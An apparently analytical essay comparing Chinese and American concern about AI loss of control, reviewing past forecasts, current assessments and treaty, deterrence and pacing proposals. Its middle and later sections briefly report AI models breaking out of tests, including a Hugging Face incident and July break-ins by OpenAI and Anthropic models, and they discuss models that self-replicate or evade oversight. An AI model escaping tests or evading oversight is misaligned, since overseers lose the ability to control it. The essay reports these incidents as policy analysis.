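| August 2024 | Sheehan: Chinese views on AI safety are changing quickly | Language changed fast, and compulsory testing did not follow | Partly borne out |
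| August 2024 | *The Economist*: the elite is divided | Scientists and Party journals still disagree | Borne out |
| August 2024 | *The Economist*: Xi might side with the worried | He warned of loss of control but accepted no slowdown | Untestable as stated |
| September 2024 | Sheehan, in Colville: an AI law is probably two or more years away | No law yet | Borne out |

### Where observers went wrong

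Several of the weaker judgments treated one text, or a handful, as the view of the whole state. The 2017 plan is the clearest case. Triolo and Webster noted that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant, which gave it a strong reason to set grand targets. According to Sheehan, the same ministry was the only part of the government that mentioned losing control of AI before ChatGPT. An observer could have cited different documents from the ministry as evidence that China was either reckless or cautious.

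The same is true of individual officials. One of the four texts Arcesati and Creemers discussed was by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who looked forward to AI merging with biological and physical systems in a new industrial revolution. Wu also represented China at Bletchley Park. Gao Wen is an even better example, because his 2021 paper is among the earliest evidence of Chinese concern and his December 2026 speech is among the latest evidence against a slowdown. He may not have changed his mind, since a scientist can believe that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, expect it to be far off, and want development to continue in the meantime.

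Another common error was to assume that the current trend would continue. Kelley expected Chinese optimism to last because the state suppressed bad news. Sheehan's title encouraged readers to expect more rapid change, although his text was more cautious. Eleven months later, Singer and Sheehan described cycles in which Chinese policy swings between control and growth. If they are right, a year or two of movement in one direction is weak evidence about the following years, which is a reason to doubt both expectations.

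Observers also mistook public silence for indifference to AI safety. Sheehan told Colville that in 2022 he would have said people in China sometimes discussed AI safety in private, but not in mainstream policy debate. A foreigner who relied on public statements, or on those in English, would have missed most of this discussion, and even Ding had missed Zhao Tingyang.

Some of the silence was real indifference, however. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Xiaomeng Lu explained that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought it enough to regulate their uses. On this account, Drexel and Kelley described the leadership of early 2023 fairly well but were wrong to attribute its lack of concern to a deep-rooted safety culture. Such a culture would have kept leaders unconcerned even as their models improved, but they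 started to worry, which is roughly what we would expect if weak models had been the reason. Lu's explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since TC260 published its first framework while China was still well behind.

### Optimists and pessimists about Beijing

Optimists, who expected Beijing to take the risk seriously, have better predicted what Chinese leaders would say. In 2018 hardly anyone would have forecast that a Chinese president would warn the world about losing control of AI. But pessimists expected the government to put content control and growth first, and they have been more accurate about what it would require of companies, since its binding rules still have those priorities.

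The score is close, and it rests on about a dozen judgments, mostly by Americans and Europeans who read one another's work. The judgments that held up best, from Ding, Allen and Creemers in 2017, described Chinese officials and scientists who disagreed or wanted two things at once, and were neither optimistic nor pessimistic. They claimed less, which made them harder to get wrong, but they were still specific enough to correct popular beliefs of the time.

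Almost all of these observers tried to forecast only China, and when they mentioned the United States, they tended to treat it as a fixed standard. In 2023 Kelley contrasted Beijing's recklessness with the ability of the United States and its allies to "build responsible safety frameworks". Sheehan used the American safety institute as a model that China might or might not copy. Within ten months of his article, Trump had revoked Biden's order and his commerce secretary had taken "safety" out of the institute's name. In August 2024, someone could have predicted every Chinese statement correctly and still been badly wrong about which country's leaders would sound more worried a year later.

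## Why current assessments disagree

It is too early to check most of the judgments made in 2025 and 2026 against later events, but readers can compare them with one another. Analysts had largely the same speeches, standards and rules to work from but reached very different conclusions.

In September 2026, The Straits Times published conflicting assessments. On the 14th, it ran a Reuters report that the Chinese authorities considered AI escaping human oversight "serious enough to plan for". The next day, it carried a column by Catherine Thorbecke, who wrote that Beijing had "a more immediate nightmare", in which people use the technology to tear society apart. Both pieces cited a new essay by security minister Chen Yixin. Two weeks later, the newspaper reprinted a *New York Times* report that China trusts strict state control and is sceptical of Western warnings.

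These articles contradict each other less than they seem to, because a government can plan for one danger, worry more about another and feel confident of handling both. The longer assessments differ in a similar way. Most answer a narrower question than whose leaders worry more about losing control of AI, and they conflict mainly when readers treat them as answers to that broader question.

### Beijing worries more

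*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) most plainly states the view that Chinese leaders are more worried than American leaders. Kulacki writes that China's top officials have put considerable effort into governing AI and "appear more concerned about that problem than US politicians". Kulacki runs the East Asia project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and wrote the article after a December 2025 meeting in Tokyo that the group co-hosted.

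The "problem" in Kulacki's article is AI's disruptive effect on society, culture and politics, not loss of control. Kulacki relies mostly on one unnamed Chinese expert, who also said that interest in AGI was not driving Party policy. The article mentions no Chinese document on runaway AI, although several would have supported its argument. The only people it describes as fearing an uncontrollable machine are American technology entrepreneurs, who Kulacki says have built bunkers because of that fear. Kulacki's evidence therefore suggests more worry about loss of control in the United States, at least among company heads. Kulacki wants the two countries to cooperate and blames American hostility for much of the difficulty. The article is more convincing as a criticism of Trump's policy than as a comparison of Chinese and American fears.

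MIRI's July 2026 memo has more evidence about loss of control. Its 12 entries include statements by Xi Jinping, other leaders, diplomats and scientists, and joint declarations that China signed. This range is the memo's main strength, because if people in such different jobs keep raising the subject for years, it is hard to dismiss their statements as one speechwriter's phrase or a gesture for one summit.

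But the most alarming words in the memo come from people with little power. The scientist Zeng Yi appears in four of the 12 entries. Zeng thought superintelligence might see people "as humans see ants", and told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to keep it safe enough. In the entry for Premier Li Qiang, Li only asks for a governance framework with broad consensus.

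MIRI's campaign for a halt depends on China's cooperation, and MIRI collected only encouraging statements, leaving out China's growth targets and its rules on political content. MIRI cites Singer and colleagues for the names of the scientists who lead CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, but omits their finding that the association had no separate staff or budget. In a later article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judged that CnAISDA had brought together leading experts but faced obstacles to turning their ambition into influence.

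MIRI claims that China has signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. It doesn't claim that Beijing worries more than Washington, but a reader could easily infer this because the only American views in its memo are in agreements that both countries joined. A similar list for the United States could include Biden's UN speech, his order's clause on models that evade human control, California's reporting law and the warnings of Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki. That list would suggest at least as much alarm if it left out Trump calling the danger a "hoax".

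The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, makes a somewhat different case. The host points to Chinese national standards that cover loss of control, and to Chinese researchers who work on the same dangers as Americans and find broadly similar solutions. Concordia has documented this work in detail, but it also benefits if foreigners take Chinese safety work seriously. The interview supports the view that many Chinese experts worry about the same things as American ones, which is a weaker claim than the popular one and easier to defend.

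### Safety as political control

Other writers think Westerners misinterpret Chinese statements when they take them to be about "AI safety". Alex Colville of the China Media Project was responding to people such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville read the regulator's 2025 standards and tried three Chinese chatbots, all from companies that had signed the 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* or helped draft the standards.

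Colville asked models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the Chinese government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some but added praise for government initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. Colville argues that a company must satisfy the regulator on questions like these before it can launch a chatbot, so this is what *anquan* means in practice, whatever the company says at conferences abroad.

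The experiment tests well whether companies follow the content rules, but it can't show whether Chinese officials also fear losing control of AI, since a model's answer about Taiwan would be the same either way. Colville also leaves out the September 2024 safety framework, in which a committee under the same regulator had described AI competing with humans for control. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also co-written a paper on international AI safety with Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. Colville takes this as a sign that the standards reflect how China mainly understands safety, but it could also mean that the same experts work on both censorship and catastrophic risk, which would count against the argument.

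In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026), a human rights researcher and advocate, warns against taking this calm at face value. The authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised surveillance, and suspended Lao's account. Censors have also removed articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Independent groups that might turn private worries into public pressure no longer exist.

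Wang concludes, mostly from evidence about surveillance and free speech, that regime security is at the core of AI safety for Beijing. Wang names loss of human control as one reason for the two governments to cooperate, but doesn't discuss any Chinese text about it. The article came out about three weeks before Xi's Shanghai speech. The article's most useful lesson is that censorship makes the calm of the Chinese public as hard to interpret as the silence of staff at Chinese companies.

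SCSP gives the most balanced version. It says Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the Chinese argue mainly about control versus speed, because the Party's immediate fear is that AI will weaken its command of information and society. As evidence, SCSP looks at which institutions have power. The security ministry and the internet regulator press for control. The economic planners and the industry ministry press for speed, and the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A smaller group, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on the dangers of the most advanced models but has much less authority. SCSP also finds little sign in public military doctrine that China's armed forces want restraint.

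Unlike Colville and Wang, SCSP acknowledges that loss of control appears in Chinese policy. But it contrasts the two countries by comparing people in different roles. The Americans it cites as weighing safety against speed are mostly company heads such as Dario Amodei, while the main Chinese figure it cites is a security minister. Like that minister, American cabinet members have talked mostly about hostile powers.

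These writers are probably right about Beijing's priorities, and clearly right about what its binding rules cover. But how Chinese leaders rank their own worries doesn't show whether they worry more than American leaders about losing control of AI. They could put political control first and loss of control fifth, and still worry about loss of control more than Trump does.

### AGI as a distant prospect

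Some analysts think China's leaders expect AI to remain an ordinary tool, which would give them little reason to fear losing control of it.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming to achieve AGI. Chan had set out much of the evidence a month earlier in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Four American companies had announced $650 billion of spending on AI for the year, much of it a bet on computing power. Chinese developers were competing in other ways, by making models cheaper to run, giving them away so that programmers around the world would build on them, and putting them into phones, cars and robots. Government programmes encouraged all of this.

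Chan names two exceptions, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, and says nothing about how much anyone in China fears losing control. Drawing a conclusion about fear from this commentary requires assuming that officials who don't aim for AGI don't expect it either. But Chan explains China's choices partly by its shortage of advanced chips, so officials could believe that AGI is near and still steer companies towards products they have the chips to build. A model can also get out of a test without matching people at everything, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The commentary is much stronger on Chan's own question, which was whether the United States was in the right race.

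For years, experts had insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and worth enormous investment. Thompson, an American journalist who claims no expertise on China, found in September 2026 that they were becoming less certain. Two reasons were Liang's leaked remarks and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without people. Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both describe AGI as their goal. More evidence had emerged by late November. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

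But nearly all of this new evidence is about companies. The older view of political leaders has held up better. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology these leaders care about most, but that Xi values it for what it can do for other industries.

Two of the explanations are cultural. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, suggested to Thompson that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about AI transforming the world. The *New York Times* report in The Straits Times contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with Western visions of apocalypse. Such differences may affect what people readily fear. But they change slowly, so they can't easily explain why Xi's language changed so much between 2024 and 2026.

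Writers also draw opposite conclusions from the premise that China isn't racing to build AGI. Some analysts think this gives China less reason to worry about losing control of AI. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found it reassuring that China didn't sound like a country racing towards superintelligence. China might not be racing because its leaders are cautious, because they don't believe in AGI, or because it is short of chips. The lack of a race is poor evidence for any one of these explanations unless the other two can be ruled out.

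### Overlap in the documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. They read each in its original language and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then graded the agreement between the two countries as strong (most or all of the material matched), moderate (it matched in part but with important differences) or weak (it mostly differed).

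Siddiqui and colleagues graded how far the two governments agree on eight kinds of risk. Agreement was strong on unreliable systems and on systems that tell users too little about how they work, moderate on five other risks, and weak only on privacy. The governments agreed less about what to do. On the whole, though, they have written fairly similar things about making AI dependable, despite their public quarrels, and negotiators could start from there.

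Loss of control falls under "dangerous capabilities", one of the categories with moderate agreement, together with weapons, hacking and mass persuasion. Agreement was quite strong on chemical and biological weapons, but weaker on models that act by themselves, copy themselves or evade oversight. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about such models, but called these "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S." Their paper is best known for finding common ground, but it also contains the most direct comparison of documents on loss of control, which found more concern in the United States. The paper's summary does not mention this difference.

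The documents also give some support to Colville and Wang. A Chinese state think tank had begun to test models on hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject under "content security" with gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft that year dropped the reference, so an analyst who had read only one draft would have been wrong about the other.

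The paper has three weaknesses as a guide to the present. Its evidence predates both the Chinese framework of September 2024 and Trump's return to office, and the American half relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump had revoked by the time the paper appeared. The paper also largely compares Chinese companies with American officials. Companies supplied 48 percent of the Chinese passages but only 12 percent of the American ones, while 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch. Because the paper was meant to find topics for dialogue, it discusses in detail only the areas of strong or moderate agreement.

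Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations to see what each country says to its own people. In this respect their design suits the question better than most, because it removes many of the diplomatic statements that inflate MIRI's list.

### An example with three dates

The table below illustrates how easily a verdict can change. It shows which country looks more concerned about loss of control in a given month, based on leaders' statements from the preceding year, documents published by then and rules in force at the time. The entries are judgments, and someone else could fairly fill in several of them differently.

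| Sign | August 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders' words | **United States**, narrowly: Biden had warned of AI coming to "govern us" | **China**: Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks, and Vance mocked worry about safety | **China**: Xi had asked countries to "forestall loss of control" |
| Official documents | **United States**: Biden's order named models that evade human control | **China**: a state committee described AI seeking power after a sudden leap | **China**: the regulator's new framework listed loss of control as a core risk |
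| Binding measures | **United States**: developers had to report any tests for self-replication | **Neither**: Trump had revoked that duty, and China's rules were mostly about content | **United States**, through California: developers must report some cases of lost control |
| Costly restraint | **Neither**: no government had slowed AI for this reason | **Neither**: still none had | **Neither**: both governments had refused a slowdown |

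A writer who looks only at leaders' words or official documents will conclude that concern was greater in the United States in 2024 and in China from 2025. Binding measures have never indicated greater concern in China, and the two countries have not differed on restraint that requires real sacrifice. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) covered two of these signs together, reporting that Beijing rejected Amodei's plan while releasing its new risk framework. The article quotes Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research group, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". An official who sees AI that way could still help to write the framework.

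Which country appears more worried depends as much on the date as on the sign. In August 2024 the United States leads on three of the four signs and China on none. In September 2025 China leads on two and the United States on none. In November 2026 China leads on two and the United States on one. Across the 12 cells, each country leads in four and neither leads in the other four, but these totals are not meaningful because they count a sentence in a speech the same as a duty to report an accident.

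Small changes to the rules would also change the answers. If the start date were September 2024, the Chinese framework would make the comparison of documents close. Leaving out state laws would change California's cell to "neither". Adding companies would probably give the United States the last cell in the bottom row, if safety was the reason Altman put off listing OpenAI's shares.

Counting every kind of AI risk would change the answer most. China would then lead on binding measures in 2024 and 2025, because its regulator could already block a chatbot's launch. Kulacki reaches roughly this conclusion. Colville considers the purpose of the same rules and is unimpressed.

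### Testing an assessment

A reader can test any new assessment without knowing Chinese, first by checking the date of its evidence, which may be much earlier than the date of publication. For Siddiqui and colleagues the gap was 14 months, and both governments had changed course in that time. Emphasis can also change when the evidence has hardly changed. Three weeks after the column about Beijing's more immediate nightmare, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) stressed that Chinese researchers and policymakers had acknowledged the risks. It cited a warning in China's new framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", and argued that both countries should slow the race. But the regulator had released that framework the day before the earlier column appeared.

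MIRI and Colville both produced real evidence, but neither used a method that could have found much against their own conclusion. MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its sample would not have included a Chinese adviser who wants development to come first. Colville put questions to chatbots, which could not have revealed an official who is very worried about self-replicating models.

The meaning of *anquan* is harder to check in translation. One rough method is to replace "AI safety" with "political stability" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says that China has raised AI safety to a top national security concern, which makes sense with either phrase. The statement is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI until someone checks which dangers the Chinese text lists. The substitution works less well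 for Xi's request to "forestall loss of control", and it doesn't work at all for a description of AI copying itself to outside servers.

The last test is whether the writer compares each piece of Chinese evidence with American evidence of the same kind. MIRI and Colville almost never do, so their work can support conclusions about China but not about how the two countries differ. Kulacki and SCSP do compare the countries, but Kulacki does so in one sentence, and SCSP compares a minister with company heads. Siddiqui and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, but nobody has yet repeated their work with documents from 2025 and 2026.

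## Policies that assume Beijing worries more

Several American proposals for dealing with AI risk rely on Chinese leaders being worried about it, but none of the main ones requires Beijing to worry more than Washington. Most require Beijing to worry enough to accept particular terms, which takes very little worry for a hotline but a great deal for letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

Advocates don't always distinguish between interest in cooperating on AI and willingness to limit it. Before the September 2026 summit, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* called for a strong treaty and noted that Xi had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance. Xi could want a joint effort without being willing to limit anything.

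The lists below reduce each argument to its premises and conclusion, with the premise about Beijing in bold.

### A halt to superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from MIRI, which also compiled the list of encouraging Chinese statements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text. Their case for it is roughly this:

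1. Superintelligence could escape control and kill everyone, and even a 10 percent chance of that is too high.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and finding out may take decades.
3. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
4. **Chinese leaders, like American ones, would accept a halt if they understood the danger.**
5. Each country could check on the other, so neither would need to trust it.
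6. Therefore the United States and China should lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe.

The premise about Beijing is a prediction. Scher and colleagues say that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they expect better understanding to change that. But it might not, since Gao Wen wrote about the danger in 2021 and still opposed a slowdown in December 2026.

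A government would have to be very worried to accept the treaty's terms. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the amount at which Biden's order only required a report. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

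Checking compliance would also be hard. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, points out that counting algorithms is much more difficult than counting missiles (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Scher and colleagues would count chips instead, because chips are expensive and specialised, and developing the most advanced AI takes thousands of them. But algorithms keep improving, so the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After two years, a permitted training run could match one that was originally nine times larger. The treaty would therefore also ban some research, and governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

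A Chinese leadership concerned mainly with political control would especially dislike this part, because Beijing punishes people who reveal embarrassing facts and would have to let foreigners question its scientists. But it might still see advantages in a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that even governments that aren't worried about AI escaping control could support one because they fear mass unemployment, misuse or a dangerous shift in the balance of power.

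If the prediction about Beijing is wrong, China will most likely never sign, which would do little harm. It would be much worse if China signed and later withdrew, because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the plan would already have given up the American lead. The chips would still exist, so a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues hope that sanctions, and sabotage if necessary, would stop it.

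Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast that Vance had read, has since described a gentler agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the team's scenario, in which the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The economy would still change very fast, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. China would give up less than under MIRI's treaty, so its leaders wouldn't need to be as frightened of AI to sign.

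### A deal backed by a threat

Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler bargain in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), which appeared that July and appealed to Trump's record as a dealmaker:

1. The winner of an uncontrolled race to superintelligence might be the AI itself.
2. Countries can ban superintelligence and still compete over ordinary AI, such as systems for drug discovery or drones.
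3. **Chinese leaders may already be worried enough to agree willingly.**
4. If they aren't, the United States can stop them alone by threatening cyberattacks on their data centres.
5. Therefore Trump should make a deal with Xi under which nobody builds superintelligence.

Hausenloy calls Chinese concern the "carrot" and American power the "stick". The evidence for Chinese concern is that many top Chinese academics have warned of existential risk, a Central Committee document listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and China's ambassador warned of "opening Pandora's box" if the two countries didn't cooperate. This is fair evidence that some Chinese experts were worried and that the Party saw AI as a possible source of emergencies. But the academics don't make policy, and neither the document nor the ambassador's warning included any concessions.

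The threat makes Hausenloy's proposal depend less on Chinese fear, but it could also prevent a deal. Chinese officials accused Amodei of trying to contain China when he asked only for chip controls and a later speed limit. They would have a much stronger case against a treaty backed by a threat of cyberattacks. If Beijing then refused, Washington would have to attack the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival or admit it had been bluffing, so being wrong about this proposal would be more dangerous than being wrong about the others.

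### Pacing the frontier

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has a much more modest aim. The center is a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Its authors, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, wanted American negotiators to use the September talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development:

1. AI companies' strongest models may soon be beyond human control, as break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July suggested.
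2. Control methods need time to catch up, and slower development would provide it.
3. **A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten Party rule, so Beijing has a selfish reason to talk.**
4. Asking has little downside.
5. Therefore the United States should ask outright whether China is open to ways of pacing development.

This is the most carefully chosen of the premises about Beijing, because it would hold even if Chinese leaders cared only about staying in power. It is still a guess about their motives, and it is a better argument for talks than for mutual restraint. Conner and colleagues think the Party probably expects an uncontrollable model to come from an American company that rushes a release, and believes its own companies are under control. If they are right, Beijing has a good reason to want American companies to slow down and much less reason to slow Chinese ones.

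Around the beginning of September, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that encouraged Conner and colleagues. Many observers took it as a list of Chinese conditions for the talks. The broadcaster asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has largely met the second condition, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. This may be too optimistic, because the broadcaster also asked Washington to publish the rules it uses to assess models, and those were still secret.

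The report proposed five results for the September meetings: a hotline, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public, and a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control. The governments agreed to the hotline, in the form of the incident channel. They also promised to continue their dialogue, but they didn't say it would cover pacing. Their published accounts include none of the other three.

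### Altman's one-page treaty

On 11 September, two weeks before the summit, Sam Altman suggested a pact that would go further. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports the interview, in which Altman argued along these lines:

1. Each country worries that the other will get superintelligence first and become too powerful.
2. **Neither should risk losing control of AI in order to win, and Xi, like Trump, should find that easy to accept.**
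3. Shared rules on development, testing and monitoring would address both dangers if the two countries or an international body oversaw them.
4. Therefore Trump and Xi should agree on a pact, which could fit on one page.

Xi would probably accept the principle, since he has publicly asked countries to "forestall loss of control". Agreeing on rules would be harder, because the two governments would have to decide which tests a model must pass "before anyone proceeds", as Altman put it, and who may inspect the companies. When the interviewer asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said it probably wouldn't. A one-page pact that went beyond such a ban would leave most of the hard questions for later.

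One advantage of Altman's proposal over MIRI's is that it gives Beijing a second motive to sign. Chinese leaders who weren't afraid of losing control of AI could still want to prevent an American monopoly on superintelligence, and joint oversight would let them see what American companies were building. But they would dislike being inspected in return. If they signed without meaning to comply, American companies would wait for test results while Chinese companies kept developing AI, until the overseers noticed.

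### What deterrence needs each side to fear

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, relies less on Chinese concern about losing control than any of these deals does. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state has two reasons to stop a rival's superintelligence project, each sufficient by itself: the rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

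Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, so they don't assume that leaders are very cautious. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. When an interviewer in Rome asked Vance about a pause, he reasoned much as those officials might.

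If Beijing alone feared losing control, deterrence would still work in both directions, because Washington would sabotage a Chinese project that threatened to give China dominance over the United States. But Beijing might act earlier, against an American system that was hard to control but not yet powerful enough to give Washington dominance. American officials who saw nothing unusual in the project could mistake the sabotage for ordinary aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues want both states to make clear in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, and this would matter even more if the two sides feared different things.

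If neither side feared losing control, the threat of sabotage would still discourage a bid for dominance, but it would do much less to prevent runaway AI. Two countries at about the same level could each run very dangerous experiments, and neither would have a reason to interfere as long as the other wasn't pulling ahead. A government that feared only falling behind could also build faster instead of sabotaging its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to choose sabotage, because waiting could leave it facing a rival's finished superintelligence.

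Other objections apply however afraid each side is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but would not plausibly halt it permanently, and warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If data centres became very resistant to hackers, the threat of sabotage would have to rely on missiles.

### "China won't slow down"

The most influential American argument against restraint also depends on a premise about Beijing. Thompson sets out the version he often hears:

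1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. **China won't slow down.**
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

Bessent used this argument on 8 September 2026, as the Center for American Progress notes, before Chinese officials had responded publicly to the summer's calls for a slowdown. They rejected Amodei's plan six days later, so Bessent had correctly predicted their answer.

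Supporters of a treaty can't treat warnings from Chinese scientists as proof that Beijing would sign it. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan also doesn't entitle opponents to assume it would reject every plan, because his included tighter chip controls as well. The evidence supports a narrower premise, that China would probably refuse a slowdown proposed now. Gao's speech in December is good evidence for that. Sheehan and Zhuang give some reason to think the answer could change, since they found scepticism in China's policy community but not outright rejection.

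Even a frightened government may refuse to slow down, so evidence that Beijing is worried doesn't refute the argument.

Bessent gave a different explanation for China's interest in talks, telling CNBC in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, an American slowdown would remove China's reason to negotiate. His explanation is hard to rule out, since China has been behind throughout the talks. But it doesn't explain why Xi warned his own Politburo about technology getting out of control.

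The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the United States can't slow down at all unless China does. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, American companies could stop for a few months and still be ahead. Amodei's plan relied on the same idea. The argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one.

It is weaker still against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what the main American safety bills would cost. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People at AI companies thought the true figure, including delays and staff, was closer to 1 percent. Later demands, such as outside audits and tracking of chips, might add another 1 percent. The United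 States then had about 10 times as much computing power as China, so if safety rules took 2 percent of its training budget, it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

These figures are rough and somewhat old, since the essay treats GPT-6 as a future model. They also don't apply to a real slowdown, whose effect would be far larger than 2 percent. Still, they show that "we would lose to China" is a poor reason to oppose a test. Astral Codex Ten adds that some opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, supported selling advanced chips to China, which could have cut the American advantage to about two to one. This criticism is weaker now that the administration has tightened chip controls.

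Thorbecke (2026) suggests in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American AI companies face the most pressure to race from one another, though they cite China as the reason they can't stop. A Chinese slowdown wouldn't reduce that pressure.

### How far each argument depends on Beijing

The table includes the argument against slowing down, since it rests on a premise about Beijing as much as the proposals do.

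| Argument | Must Beijing worry more, or only enough? | Would it survive if China worried mainly about political control? | Cost if the premise about Beijing is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: halt superintelligence | Enough to stop for years and admit inspectors | Partly. A halt could help the Party, but inspections would be hard to accept | Little if China never signs. A lost lead if it signs and walks out |
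| RealClearWire: a deal backed by a threat | Enough to agree without the threat | Partly. The threat would have to do more of the work | A cyber conflict or a failed bluff |
| Center for American Progress: discuss pacing | Enough to talk | Yes. It assumes that the Party wants to protect its rule | Some negotiating time |
| Altman, in Ma: a short treaty | Enough to accept shared tests and oversight | Perhaps. Fear of American dominance could replace fear of losing control | American delays while China cheats |
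| Hendrycks and colleagues: deterrence | Neither. Fear of a dominant rival is enough | Yes | Weaker protection against runaway AI |
| "China won't slow down", in Thompson | Neither. Beijing only has to be unwilling | Yes | Both countries race when they could have slowed down |

The deals also depend on Washington worrying enough. Their advocates devote less effort to that premise because they are trying to persuade Americans, but it is at least as doubtful as the premise about Beijing. In September 2026 the American president called the danger a "hoax".

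### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan has proposed an approach that requires less agreement than any of the treaties. He calls it "AI safety in parallel" and describes it in Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July:

1. Even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful.
2. **China, like the United States, has its own security reasons to make its AI safer, whatever the other country does.**
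3. Each would do this better if it knew more about the other's tests, rules and emerging threats.
4. Therefore the two governments should share such knowledge now and treat binding agreements as a bonus.

Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Chinese regulators have more experience running a national system for registering and testing models, and have since used the tools they built for controlling information to restrict companion chatbots. The approach could therefore partly work even if Chinese concern were mainly political, because an official who cares only about censorship still needs models that obey.

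Some methods of testing for a dangerous ability also help people build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If the technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

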